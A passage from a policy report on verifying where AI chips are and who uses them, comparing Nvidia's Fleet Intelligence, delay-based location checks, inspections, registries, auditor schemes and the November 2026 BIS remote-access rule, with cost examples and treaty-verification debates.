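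With Hopper chips, the service would provide much weaker evidence. The customer installs the agent with administrator rights and can read its source code, so a skilled engineer could write a version that reports GPUs that are not there. Nvidia might notice if thousands of them had very similar temperatures, but a careful engineer could vary the readings. Megaspeed began importing GPUs in 2023, before Blackwell chips were available, so some of its stock probably could not have attested through Fleet Intelligence.

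Like other location checks, Fleet Intelligence does not show who is renting a chip. Nvidia says it is separately applying the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access.

### Owners outside the requirement

The November requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States and, as reported, does not cover distributors, resellers or companies that buy chips for their own use. A buyer posing as an end user, as Company-1 allegedly did in the Supermicro case, might therefore not have to install the agent. The requirement also seems to leave out Chinese-owned companies based in California, such as RiCloud AI, at least for chips they keep in the United States.

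The figure of 100,000 GPUs also does not mean that Nvidia has located 100,000 chips at risk of diversion. It is smaller than Megaspeed's reported imports alone, and the reports do not say how many of the GPUs are outside the United States or can attest. TecnoAndroid similarly says that the figure shows how widely customers have deployed the software but not how well it prevents diversion.

Nvidia's main leverage is future business, so a neocloud that hopes to buy the next generation of chips has good reason to cooperate, particularly if it also wants partner status. That leverage doesn't work on a shell company that plans to make one purchase and disappear, and the requirement doesn't cover chips already smuggled into China.

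### What an outside auditor could check

The agent's code is public, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence Agent* lists separate parts of the program for enrolling servers, collecting attestation evidence and sending out data. An auditor could therefore use the code to check what leaves a customer's server, but not how Nvidia's own servers process that data or calculate a location.

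BIS will also need to know where its audit data come from. Customers can download reports from Fleet Intelligence, but a dishonest customer could edit the file before giving it to BIS. BIS could avoid this by getting the results directly from Nvidia. Better still, an inspector could choose GPUs at random and request an attestation from each. For a Hopper chip, the inspector would need another form of attestation or a physical inspection.

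To test the location estimates, BIS could measure how long the same GPUs take to respond to landmark servers that Nvidia does not control. It could also ask cooperative companies to move some GPUs between countries without telling Nvidia, and count how often the software detected the move. An audit should also establish whether a location on the dashboard is a measurement or just the compute zone where the customer enrolled the server.

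The most useful check would be to compare the list of enrolled GPUs with Nvidia's sales records and the customer's export licences, which would reveal chips that were never enrolled. Nvidia could do much of this comparison with its own data, but it could lose a customer each time it reports a discrepancy. BIS therefore has good reason to ask for the enrolment list and the sales records and compare them itself.

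## Studies that compare the methods on cost and reliability

BIS can't afford to use every method on every exported chip, so it needs to know which methods detect the most smuggling per dollar. CSET published the most direct comparison in 2026. That year, Avellar and Grunewald described checks that could start within about a year, and Ansari rated how close 20 hardware mechanisms are to being usable.

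### Five methods and four criteria

*Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, reviews physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes GPS, inference from nearby networks and delay-based checks. A method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable to be effective. Feldgoise summarised the report in his interview with Tavenner.

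Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods did not meet the security criterion, and some also missed verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria, so a better video system could qualify later.

The methods that failed have obvious loopholes. In a mail-in inspection, the owner sends a chip to an inspector, who confirms its identity. This shows that the owner can still get hold of the chip, but a smuggler could have brought it back from Shenzhen for the inspection. The owner also has to take a server apart and do without the chip while it is away, which makes frequent checks impractical.

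In a video inspection, an employee walks through the data centre with a camera while an auditor watches. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the owner could stage the scene or generate the video with AI. The auditor can make this harder by directing the camera, for example by suddenly asking to see the back of a particular rack.

| Method | What the regulator gets | One way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | A look at the chip where it is installed | Dummy servers with copied labels |
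| Mail-in inspection | The chip itself, somewhere else | Bring the chip back for the test |
| Video inspection | Pictures of the chip and the room | Stage or synthesise the video |
| Inventory tool | The customer's records, or readings from its servers | Edit the records or the software |
| GPS | A position calculated from satellite signals | Broadcast imitation signals |
| Nearby networks | A position inferred from the chip's connections | Imitate or redirect the connections |
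| Delay-based check | The time a signed reply took | Steal the chip's key and answer from nearby |

As the table shows, physical inspections and delay checks, the two methods that passed, can also be cheated. The Supermicro indictment describes preparations to deceive both a company audit and a Commerce Department check, so physical inspections should count as passing only if inspectors test the equipment. For delay checks to pass, the chip must protect its key.

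CSET's standard is also stricter than the July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, which would have accepted periodic certifications from US-headquartered companies that Commerce trusted. A company that certifies its own chips presumably relies on its own inventory, and CSET found inventory tools insecure. That risk may be acceptable with a large American cloud company, which has much to lose, but self-certification would be a poor way to check unfamiliar resellers.

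### More than 10 million scenarios

CSET compared physical inspections with delay checks by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, it modelled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Delay checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

The large number of scenarios suggests that the result held across the whole range of values that CSET considered. But a large number is easy to reach, since a model with seven uncertain inputs and ten possible values for each already has 10 million combinations. Running more combinations also doesn't correct a model that leaves out something important.

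A simplified version of the calculation suggests why the result could be so stable. Let C be the cost of checking one chip, f the share of checked chips that smugglers have diverted, and p the probability that the check notices a diverted chip. Each check then finds f × p diverted chips on average, so the cost of finding one is

C / (f × p).

If inspectors choose chips at random, f is the same for inspections as for delay checks that cover every chip, so it cancels out when we compare the two. The total amount of smuggling, perhaps the most uncertain number in the debate, therefore does not affect which method finds more chips per dollar. Only C and p matter, so the comparison depends heavily on the price of a landmark network.

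### What a landmark network costs

The available cost estimates vary widely. In 2024, Brass and Aarne estimated for IAPS that a software-only, delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. If a system used 100 to 500 landmark servers and each cost about $25,000 a year, the total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $12.5 million to $62.5 million over five years.

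Part of the difference is the number of servers. Brass and Aarne thought several dozen would be enough to show that chips were outside the restricted countries. According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), an article critical of chip tracking, CSET gives a range of 39 to 500 servers. The upper end matches the AI Frontiers figure for good accuracy worldwide.

The number of servers can't fully explain the lower estimate, which only makes sense if each server is also much cheaper. At $25,000 each, even 39 servers would cost $975,000 a year, almost all of Brass and Aarne's four-year budget of $1 million. To run 39 servers for four years within that budget, an operator could spend at most about $6,400 a year on each, and that would leave nothing for programmers.

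A small virtual server, which is a share of a cloud company's machine, can serve as a landmark and may cost only a few hundred dollars a year. IAPS recommends renting landmarks from cloud companies partly for this reason. Paying $25,000 a year makes more sense for a dedicated machine with a good connection and better protection against tampering, which a regulator might want if it planned to punish companies based on the measurements.

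| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of landmarks | Several dozen, by Brass and Aarne's reckoning | 100–500 |
| Period | Several years | One year |
| Cost | Less than $1 million | $2.5–12.5 million |
| What the money covers | Setting up and maintaining a software-only system | The servers |

The higher estimate leaves out software development, and the lower one seems too low to cover officials' investigations of failed checks. CBO's estimate of $12 million for the Chip Security Act from 2026 to 2031 covers work at BIS, not a landmark network. Together, that work and the most expensive network would cost about $15 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, so the combined cost would be about 3 percent of that request.

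Chipmakers and data centres would have costs too. Nvidia would have to develop, test and maintain the firmware, and customers would have to let the messages through their firewalls. These costs could easily exceed the price of the servers, particularly if an update interrupted work in large data centres. The $1 million is therefore not the full cost of tracking the world's AI chips, though the public share looks modest.

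### An example with a million chips

Suppose exporters have sold a million chips and smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them, or 1 percent. The most expensive landmark network would cost $12.50 per chip per year. Suppose also that a visit to a data centre costs $10,000 and inspectors can properly test 100 chips per visit, or $100 per chip. The visit costs are invented for illustration and don't come from CSET's model.

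| Method | Cost per chip checked | Cost per diverted chip found |
|---|---|---|
| Random inspections that notice every diverted chip | $100 | $10,000 |
| Delay checks that notice every diverted chip | $12.50 | $1,250 |
| Delay checks that notice half of them | $12.50 | $2,500 |
| Delay checks that notice one in ten | $12.50 | $12,500 |
| Inspections at sites where 10 percent of chips are missing | $100 | $1,000 |

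In this example, delay checks work much better than random inspections even if smugglers can evade them half the time, and work worse only if they miss more than seven out of eight diverted chips. They would miss that many only if smugglers found a cheap way to copy the chips' keys or to make distant chips respond in time.

A good tip can make an inspection ten times as productive as a random visit, which is enough for inspections to beat the most expensive landmark network (last row of the table). BIS has always used tips and intelligence to choose some of its targets, so a comparison based only on random visits would understate how well inspections work.

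Inspections also cost less per chip at larger sites. If a visit costs $10,000, inspecting a buyer with a single eight-chip server costs $1,250 per chip. Testing 1,000 chips in one trip to a huge data centre would cost $10 per chip, slightly less than the most expensive network. CSET never found a case in which inspections did better, so it presumably assumed costlier inspections, a cheaper network or a larger number of chips. Its result is convincing for many chips scattered across many sites, but anyone applying it to a few very large sites should check those assumptions first.

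### What chips per dollar leaves out

A method can find chips at low cost but find only a few of them. Regulators also care about how many chips it finds in total and what they can do with each finding. A failed delay check is only a lead, because a bad cable can produce the same reading as a smuggled chip. An inspector who finds a dummy server with a transplanted label has much better evidence for a prosecutor. Feldgoise therefore sees inspections as a useful supplement to delay checks, especially for following up suspicions.

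Location checks may also deter smuggling, because smugglers would have to spend money to get around them and some would give up. Feldgoise says it is impossible to know exactly how many. Counting only the diverted chips that are detected therefore leaves out a benefit of both methods. If a method deterred all smuggling, the count would be zero and the method would look useless.

He also says that delay checks have serious limitations. One is that some controlled chips lack the trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that stores the attestation key and signs the chip's replies. According to the R Street Institute, CSET considered three ways of producing the signature on chips that do have one:

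- Ordinary software is the cheapest option but the least secure.
- New hardware is the most secure but can't help with chips already sold.
- Firmware falls between the two, and CSET recommends it.

In the R Street article, Mark Dalton objects that CSET chose firmware because it was the least bad option. This is a weak objection, because every real option trades off security, cost and the number of chips covered. His stronger argument is that the trusted execution environment exists to protect customers' data, and that connecting it to a network for location checks would give attackers a new way in. He even says this would defeat the environment's purpose.

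Chips already answer attestation challenges through the server's CPU. A location check could use the same path, so the protected part of the chip would not need its own internet connection. Flaws in the new firmware are a more realistic danger than such a connection, and independent security tests before the rollout would be worth their cost.

Dalton also points out that attackers could flood the landmark servers with traffic or interfere with the delays. Such attacks would mostly cause failed checks, which would be a nuisance under the Chip Security Act. Landmarks that controlled operating licences would need much better protection.

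Dalton also objects that countries could put smuggled chips where the location estimates are ambiguous. This is a weakness near borders, but this tactic would limit where smugglers could build.

### Checking the buyer and the use

CSET compared ways of finding a chip. Avellar and Grunewald also cover who has the chip and what they are using it for. They define verification as getting information that shows with high confidence whether someone has violated the export controls. They chose methods that could be ready in about a year without a large increase in government staff.

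| What BIS wants to know | Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chip is | On-site inspection | Effective | Expensive, so best for high-risk exports |
| Where the chip is | Remote video inspection | Cheaper than a visit | Easier to stage or fake |
| Where the chip is | Delay-based check | Cheap and almost immediate | Shows little during shipping and storage |
| Who the buyer is | Enhanced customer check | Can uncover hidden owners before a sale | Can't monitor the buyer continuously |
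| What the chip is for | Comparison of the declared use with public records | Can expose an implausible order | Does not observe what the chip computes |

Avellar and Grunewald are more favourable to video than CSET is, but they are looking for methods that BIS can combine, and they think a method can be valuable if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion is still possible. By CSET's criteria, a video call isn't secure enough to be the only evidence of where a chip is. It could still settle a minor doubt about a customer with a good record.

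Location checks would also come too late for many diversions. On 1 October 2026, the United States arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China using paperwork that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Screening the customer before the sale would have been more likely to stop the shipment, although a well-prepared shell company might have passed.

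Comparing declared uses with public records could soon become more important. Avellar and Grunewald suggested that cloud companies might also do this if BIS began to regulate remote access, which it did in November 2026. A cloud company could ask why a small trading firm needed thousands of GPUs for three months. But a Chinese AI developer could rent through a firm with a more plausible business, and the records would not show who was using the chips.

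### Accredited private auditors

BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could carry out any of these checks. BIS has the legal authority, but Avellar and Grunewald wrote in 2026 that it has a small budget and outdated technology. Even the requested $450 million would not give it all the resources it needs. They therefore think it most practical for private companies to do much of the work alongside BIS.

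Exporters know their customers and could begin quickly, either voluntarily or because BIS made checks a condition of export. But a seller who finds a problem may lose the sale. Independent auditors have less to lose, and BIS could accredit them, but no such system exists yet. Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald of IAPS have proposed one in a separate report.

An auditor whom the exporter chooses and pays would also have a reason not to inspect thoroughly. In the Supermicro case, the accused allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors itself, repeating a random share of their visits and withdrawing accreditation from those who falsify results. If BIS repeated 5 percent of visits, an auditor who falsified 20 reports would have about a 64 percent chance of having at least one rechecked. That would probably deter a firm whose business depended on its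 accreditation.

Private auditors might also find it easier than US officials to get into foreign data centres. An exporter could write a right of access into the sales contract, whereas US officials may need the local government's agreement. A smuggler could still refuse to let the auditors in, but the refusal would be a reason to stop selling to that customer.

### Remote checks before visits

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that delay checks should trigger video or on-site inspections, which would combine the low cost of the checks with the better evidence from inspections. The example of a million chips shows how large the gain could be.

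Suppose the delay check flags all 10,000 diverted chips and, at the 5 percent error rate that Sheng and colleagues measured, wrongly flags 49,500 others. About 17 percent of the 59,500 flagged chips would be diverted, compared with 1 percent of all chips. Inspecting every flagged chip at $100 each would cost about $6 million. The landmark network would bring the total to about $18.5 million, or $1,850 for each diverted chip found and confirmed. Finding them all through inspections alone would cost $100 million, or $10,000 each.

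Video calls could shorten the list further. If they cleared four-fifths of the false alarms, BIS would save about $4 million in visits, minus the cost of the calls. But if smugglers faked a quarter of the calls about diverted chips, 2,500 of those chips, worth $75 million at $30,000 each, would escape detection. BIS should therefore use video to clear a chip only where the customer has little reason to cheat or other evidence supports an innocent explanation. In the remaining cases, the calls can help inspectors decide which site to visit first.

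These figures overstate the travel costs, because false alarms tend to come in groups. They are also based on the assumption that no diverted chip passes the delay check, so BIS would need to reserve some of its inspection budget for chips that pass.

Avellar and Grunewald say that verification has to come with investigations and, when these confirm a violation, enforcement. A list of 10,000 missing chips would be of limited use if BIS had enough investigators to pursue only a few of the companies that lost them.

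### How ready the hardware is

Ansari asks whether engineers can build the mechanisms that policy papers describe, a more basic question than CSET's. In a taxonomy from April 2026, Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by whether they monitor how people use chips, verify their claims or enforce rules. Ansari then rates each mechanism on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, a common nine-step measure of how mature a technology is.

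| Ansari's rating | Readiness level | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or production systems exist |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Engineers have work to do, but no basic research |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype |
| Speculative | 1 | An idea without a clear way to build it |

The ratings come from a review of published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Even so, a rating of "currently deployable" is only weak evidence that a mechanism would resist cheating. Cloud companies' billing records get this rating because the companies already collect data on what type of chips customers use, for how many hours, and with how much power. But one company's records don't show what a customer is renting elsewhere, or what someone is doing with privately owned chips.

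Software can also classify the work that chips are doing. In one set of tests, classifiers used signs such as power consumption and network traffic to identify AI training across ten kinds of model with 95 percent accuracy. Ansari considers the method deployable where the operator cooperates, but only near-term where the operator might disguise the work, because nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate evasion. Customer checks by cloud companies are also near-term. They are simple for one provider to carry out, but a customer who is refused can divide the work among several others.

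Electricity use is another clue. Training BLOOM, a large language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 150 kilowatts. Inspectors could look for this kind of sustained demand, and infrared images might reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. However, climate simulations and financial models also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often inspectors relying on power readings would mistake them for AI training. Power monitoring could help find a large hidden site but would be weak evidence of what was happening inside.

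Meters inside the chip would provide more direct evidence of use, but Ansari rates them as still requiring R&D. Much of what a treaty would need also requires R&D. Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model and enforcement built into the hardware are also among the least mature mechanisms. Unlike the methods on Avellar and Grunewald's list, these could not be ready within a year.

Ansari's estimates for developing and spreading such hardware add up to five and a half to eight years. If the work had begun when the taxonomy appeared, the hardware would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari worries that by then chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in so few companies and countries, which would make it harder to get the mechanisms into every chip.

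The forecast could be too pessimistic if a government paid for faster development or if data centres replaced their chips sooner. It could also be too optimistic, since rival states would need time to test each other's hardware before trusting it. In either case, states that signed a treaty in the next few years would have to start with less precise tools, such as declarations, inspections, cloud records and electricity meters.

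## Where the proposals disagree

The table compares the main proposals. The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026, so its row describes what it would do.

| Proposal | What it shows | Who runs it | Who sees the data | Compulsory? | What follows a failed check | New hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner registry | Who holds each chip and where they say it is | BIS or an international body | The registry's keeper and its inspectors | Yes in most designs, at least for sellers or large owners | Questions to the last recorded owner, then an investigation | No |
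| Delay-based checks | The furthest a chip can be from a landmark | A regulator, chipmaker or contractor | Whoever runs the landmarks | Only if a law, licence or sales contract requires them | Repeat tests, then an inspection | Usually not, though some older chips have no protected key |
| Operating licences | Whatever the regulator asks before renewing | One regulator, or several jointly | The regulator | Yes, because the chip enforces them | The chip slows or stops when its licence runs out | Not for the basic version, but a robust one needs a security module |
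| Chip Security Act | Whether a chip has gone to a country of concern | Exporters, under Commerce Department rules | Exporters, and BIS when a check fails | Yes, with some choice of method | A report to BIS | No |
| Nvidia's software | Roughly where a GPU is and, on newer models, whether its firmware is genuine | Nvidia and the customer | The customer, and US officials during audits | For cloud companies outside the US that specialise in AI | Nvidia has announced no penalty | No, but attestation needs a Blackwell or later chip |
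| Inspections | Whether a chip was there on the day | BIS, private auditors or treaty inspectors | The inspectors and whoever sent them | Only where a law, contract or treaty gives access | An investigation | No |

### Location or ownership

Most of the debate in Washington is about location. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every chip that leaves the United States "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", Eastland reports. The registries that Shavit and CNAS proposed focus on who owns each chip. IAPS and Al Ramiah and colleagues want to track both. The argument for tracking only location is that a regulator can check it remotely and cheaply, and that a banned chip in China is a violation whoever owns it.

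The BIS rule of November 2026 makes it hard to argue that location checks alone are enough for US export enforcement. Whether a server going to Malaysia needs a licence now depends partly on whether the buyer has an American parent, even if the server would end up in the same rack either way. A location check can't determine whether the sale needed a licence, so BIS needs ownership records as well.

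Ownership would matter less under a treaty, because a state that had promised to limit AI training on its territory would be responsible for all the chips there, including privately owned ones. This may be why Baker's declarations include each chip's location but not its owner. Scher and Thiergart also make locating AI chips the first of their three policy goals, and the check for forbidden training depends on it. The two sides disagree mostly because they have different purposes.

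### Outside China or at a known address

Brass and Aarne want owners to prove only that a chip is outside the restricted countries, as did the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act. Under this approach, owners reveal little and only a few landmarks are needed. Baker wants to know the specific site where a chip is located, as do Al Ramiah and colleagues. Nvidia's visits to customers after delivery also help establish this.

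Knowing the country is enough to detect a chip that has crossed a border, but the November rule also restricts moves within a country. Suppose an owner has two data centres 20 km apart near Kuala Lumpur, and only one of them rents chips to Chinese developers. The owner might need a licence to move 1,000 GPUs from one to the other, but the GPUs would pass every delay check from Singapore before and after the move. To enforce this part of the rule, BIS has to know which building a chip is in.

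Treaty inspectors would need addresses too. Scher and Thiergart would exclude data centres too small for a large training run, but they warn that a developer could hide a run by spreading it over sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites. They also consider it an advantage that remote checks may reveal only a chip's general location. A state might give the addresses of its commercial data centres but keep its military ones vague, and its rival would have to decide whether to accept that. The precision needed depends on the purpose of the check, but how much secrecy a government should give up for it is a question of values.

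### The maker, Washington or an international body

Nvidia's approach is for the maker to run the system. Nvidia issued the chips' keys, and many customers already use its software. But the software covers only Nvidia's products, while the Trump administration's July 2025 call for location checks also concerned AMD's chips, according to CNews' *Nvidia будет программно отслеживать местонахождение своих чипов* (2025). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's testimony that the supply chain is complicated also weakens the case for relying on Nvidia alone.

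It is also unclear who would provide the evidence for US audits. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers verify their own chips for the Commerce Department. According to TechRadar, Nvidia will verify the chips during BIS inspections. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the cloud companies must supply the location information. This matters because a customer that compiles its own evidence can leave things out.

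CNAS would have BIS keep the records, and Rehman wants the Chip Security Act to make the government's record mandatory. BIS can demand information from every chipmaker and punish false reports. But the November rule removed BIS's special authorisation for approved data centres, according to Holland & Knight. That apparently ended those operators' duty to keep inventories and report to BIS twice a year. The new monthly reports on sales to American-owned buyers show what suppliers shipped but not whether the buyers still have it.

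Some people also distrust the government's handling of such records. At the Senate hearing in December, Warren said the Commerce Department had "reportedly muzzled investigators who were looking into Megaspeed", according to the transcript that Hendrix published. The allegation is unproven, but outsiders can't easily test such claims if only one agency sees the records.

The country where the chips are could also keep records. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia can send officials into these data centres without asking a foreign government. But it may have a reason to hide what they find, because the Bureau of Industry and Security, in its November rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*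 (2026), threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls.

When the aim is to enforce US law, the dispute is mainly about facts, such as who can get into the data centres and who has a reason to report honestly. BIS can use more than one source. If it received Nvidia's sales figures and Malaysia's import records separately, it could look for chips that appear in only one of them.

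### What a rival government could trust

An international agreement needs records that governments can believe even when they suspect each other of cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a "Prover", which tries to show that it is keeping an agreement, and a "Verifier", which examines the evidence. Under US export controls, the US government is the Verifier and foreign chip owners are the Provers. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would have to be both.

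A tool that works well for export control could therefore be nearly useless for verifying a treaty. Suppose the United States declared that it had a million AI chips and offered China the results from Fleet Intelligence as proof. Nvidia would have issued the certificates, timed the replies and calculated the locations. BIS could reasonably trust such evidence about a Malaysian reseller, because Nvidia is subject to US law. For the same reason, a Chinese official would have to consider whether the US government had told Nvidia to leave out 50,000 chips. An American official would have similar doubts about records from Huawei.

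Delay measurements would transfer fairly well to a treaty. China could use its own landmark server to time an American chip's reply, and physics would limit how far away the chip could be, whether or not the United States was honest. But China would still depend on an American manufacturer for proof of which chip had replied. Inspections are easier to share because each side can send its own people. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. They also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which work for many kinds of agreement.

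A trusted count of chips would not show whether anyone was using them for forbidden training. Satellite images and spying can reveal how much a rival is building but little about its computations, so Harack and colleagues think the inspected state has to cooperate. Scher and Thiergart describe one method, "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs its chips' work, lets the other side check the log, and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

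A country with a million H100s would have to account for more than 99.6 percent of their chip-hours in a year to rule out the training run that Shavit describes. That run would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year, using about 35 million chip-hours, and a million H100s provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year.

Checking the log could mean running some of the work again, and that work may be secret. The information that shows a state is complying can also make that state less secure, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. In one scheme they propose, data centres would install simple hardware used only for verification. A separate data centre that both sides had examined would then process the evidence without revealing the secrets in it.

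Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that intelligence agencies and armed forces use the chips, and that developers can split training among distant sites with little loss of efficiency.

Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic. They call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order" and expect it will be hard to verify that nobody is carrying out a large training run. Scher contributed to both works, so the difference may be partly one of emphasis. It is also factual, and engineers could start to settle the facts by building a small shared data centre and inviting both governments to attack it.

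Whether such a project is worth paying for depends on the purpose of tracking. Scher and Thiergart note that international cooperation might be unnecessary if export controls and strong security around trained models preserved the US lead, at least in the short term. People who hope for that outcome need tools that the US government trusts and have little reason to make them acceptable to China. People who expect to need a treaty have good reason to involve China in the design early, because China would find it hard to accept a system that had been used for years to keep chips from Chinese companies.

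### Investigate or stop the chip

Avellar and Grunewald would respond to a failed check with an inspection, and the Chip Security Act would require a report to BIS. The CNAS proposal of 2024, Petrie and Barnett would allow officials to stop a chip from working, and Representative Foster plans a licensing bill for 2027. Trials could establish how often the checks fail by mistake and how easily owners can disable the locks, but how many honest owners' data centres it is acceptable to shut down to stop one smuggler is a value judgement. Most of the owners who would suffer from mistakes are foreigners with no vote in the United States.

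Nvidia and BIS also penalise companies by blocking future sales, a step between an investigation and a shutdown. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and under the November rule, data centres that continue serving restricted customers without a licence "face future export restrictions". A penalised company's existing chips keep working, but it can't easily replace or add to them. This seriously threatens a cloud company that wants to grow, but it would do little to stop a government that already had enough chips for one secret training run.

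### Systems that some states could defeat

Barnett wants tamper-resistant chips with location checks that owners can't turn off. Scher and Thiergart assume the cheaters will be well-funded states and doubt that existing chips are secure enough to stop them. Brass and Aarne accept a weaker system for export enforcement, as do Avellar and Grunewald, because it would still make smuggling more expensive.

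Each side has a good argument for its own purpose. If a flawed system cut smuggling from 300,000 chips a year to 150,000, Chinese developers would have noticeably less computing power, and the system would probably be worth its cost. A treaty could fail because of a much smaller gap. In the country with a million H100s, a government that could fake the records of 4,000 of them could carry out the year-long training run without being caught, even if the system worked for the other 99.6 percent.

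The proposals also disagree on the factual question of whether several weak checks can make a strong one. Harack and colleagues regard every verification tool as imperfect and recommend combining tools that make up for each other's weaknesses. Three independent checks that each detect a violation half the time would together detect it 87.5 percent of the time.

Several of the proposed checks could fail together. A state that could extract the chips' private keys would defeat both attestation and the delay checks that rely on it. Inspections and whistleblowers have different weaknesses, so adding them to a delay check would probably help more than adding another remote method that used the same keys.

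### Updating existing chips or waiting

Petrie, IAPS and CSET favour firmware updates, which could cover many of the chips already in use, while the hardened module that CNAS proposed in 2024 and Barnett's compulsory checks are for new chips. Waiting for new hardware looks less harmful if the number of chips grows quickly. If the world's stock doubled every year, chips sold before the new hardware arrived would be only an eighth of the total three years later. But if that total were eight million, there would still be a million older chips, enough for many large training runs.

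Scher and Thiergart also describe adding a second processor alongside chips already in use. In November 2024, they thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the flexHEG security hardware in less than two years, then retrofit it to existing chips. That estimate now looks optimistic, because Ansari's review in April 2026 still ranked enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms. Installing the processors would also mean opening the servers, which would be practical in data centres a state had declared under a treaty, but much less so for chips scattered among resellers' customers.

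The dispute is mostly about facts, above all how soon secure hardware will be ready and how well firmware will resist attack until then. Governments can start with firmware and require something better later, as the second stage of the Chip Security Act would allow. This approach is less suited to a treaty between rivals, because neither side is likely to give up much in return for checks it thinks the other can defeat.

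### Forbidden customers in permitted places

Even if all these disputes were settled, a forbidden customer could still remotely use a correctly located chip with a known owner. Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of the controls. If the aim is to keep the hardware out of China, remote access does no harm and even has an advantage, because the data centre can cut off a customer at once. If the aim is to limit what Chinese companies can develop, a rented chip in Malaysia may be as useful to them as a smuggled one in Shenzhen. BIS now takes the second view, and warns in its November rule that remote computing power could help train models for weapons development and cyber-espionage.

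Remote access grew as export controls tightened. In October 2023 BIS banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't say whether the ban covered renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, while Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips seemed free to rent them there.

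BIS restricted the practice gradually. In May 2025 it warned about cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS said that supplying such companies with chips was a sign that the chips might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026 it applied a related condition to chips that companies may legally sell to China. A notice in the Federal Register requires the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

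The November rule's threshold of 12 million units applies however the customer plans to use the computing power, with one exception for recommendation systems. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA. At full capacity, 750 H100s would need more than five years to complete a training run that 4,000 could finish in one. BIS will consider licence applications case by case. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

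The rule also covers customers who act for someone else. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers need a licence if customers use remote access to train or supply models for restricted companies. A Singaporean firm therefore can't avoid the rule by renting the chips itself and giving the finished model to a Chinese partner.

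There are still several ways around it. WilmerHale explains that BIS adds up the computing power at one data centre or at "linked data centers", which share work "as a unified whole". A Chinese developer might rent the equivalent of 700 H100s from each of six unconnected data centres, or 4,200 in total, without any data centre reaching the threshold, although splitting a training run among them would make it slower.

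The exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. A data centre needs no licence if it provides computing power only for such a system and the exporter reports the arrangement. The customer must use the system only for this purpose, but a retailer could rank products on its rented GPUs during the day and train a language model on them at night without changing the chips' location or owner.

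Confidential computing can also prevent data centres from seeing what their customers are doing. An operator might know who is paying for a GPU but not whether that customer is training a model for somebody else. To find out, it would have to inspect the customer's work or rely on indirect signs such as power consumption. How much privacy cloud customers should lose to such checks is a question of values, and the checks would affect many companies with no connection to China.

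Registries and location checks could still help by showing how much computing power a data centre has. If a site had 10,000 H100s and its customer list accounted for only 6,000, BIS could ask who was using the rest. This is a simple form of the accounting a treaty would need, but a dishonest data centre could add invented customers to the list.

BIS may also face a challenge to its authority. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the bureau now says that providing such computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. In WilmerHale's narrower account, the older rule applies if, for example, a restricted company buys the chips or uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

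The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department authority to regulate remote access, according to The Standard. Since the department has already issued a rule, the Act's main effect would probably be to make that rule, or a stricter one, easier to defend in court. The Act would not make it easier to find out who was using a chip.

Congress had not passed the Remote Access Security Act by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Eastland does not name it among the three chip bills in the defence package, but one of those three, the AI Overwatch Act, has its own provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely. Nvidia supports writing the November rule into law, according to Hindustan Times.
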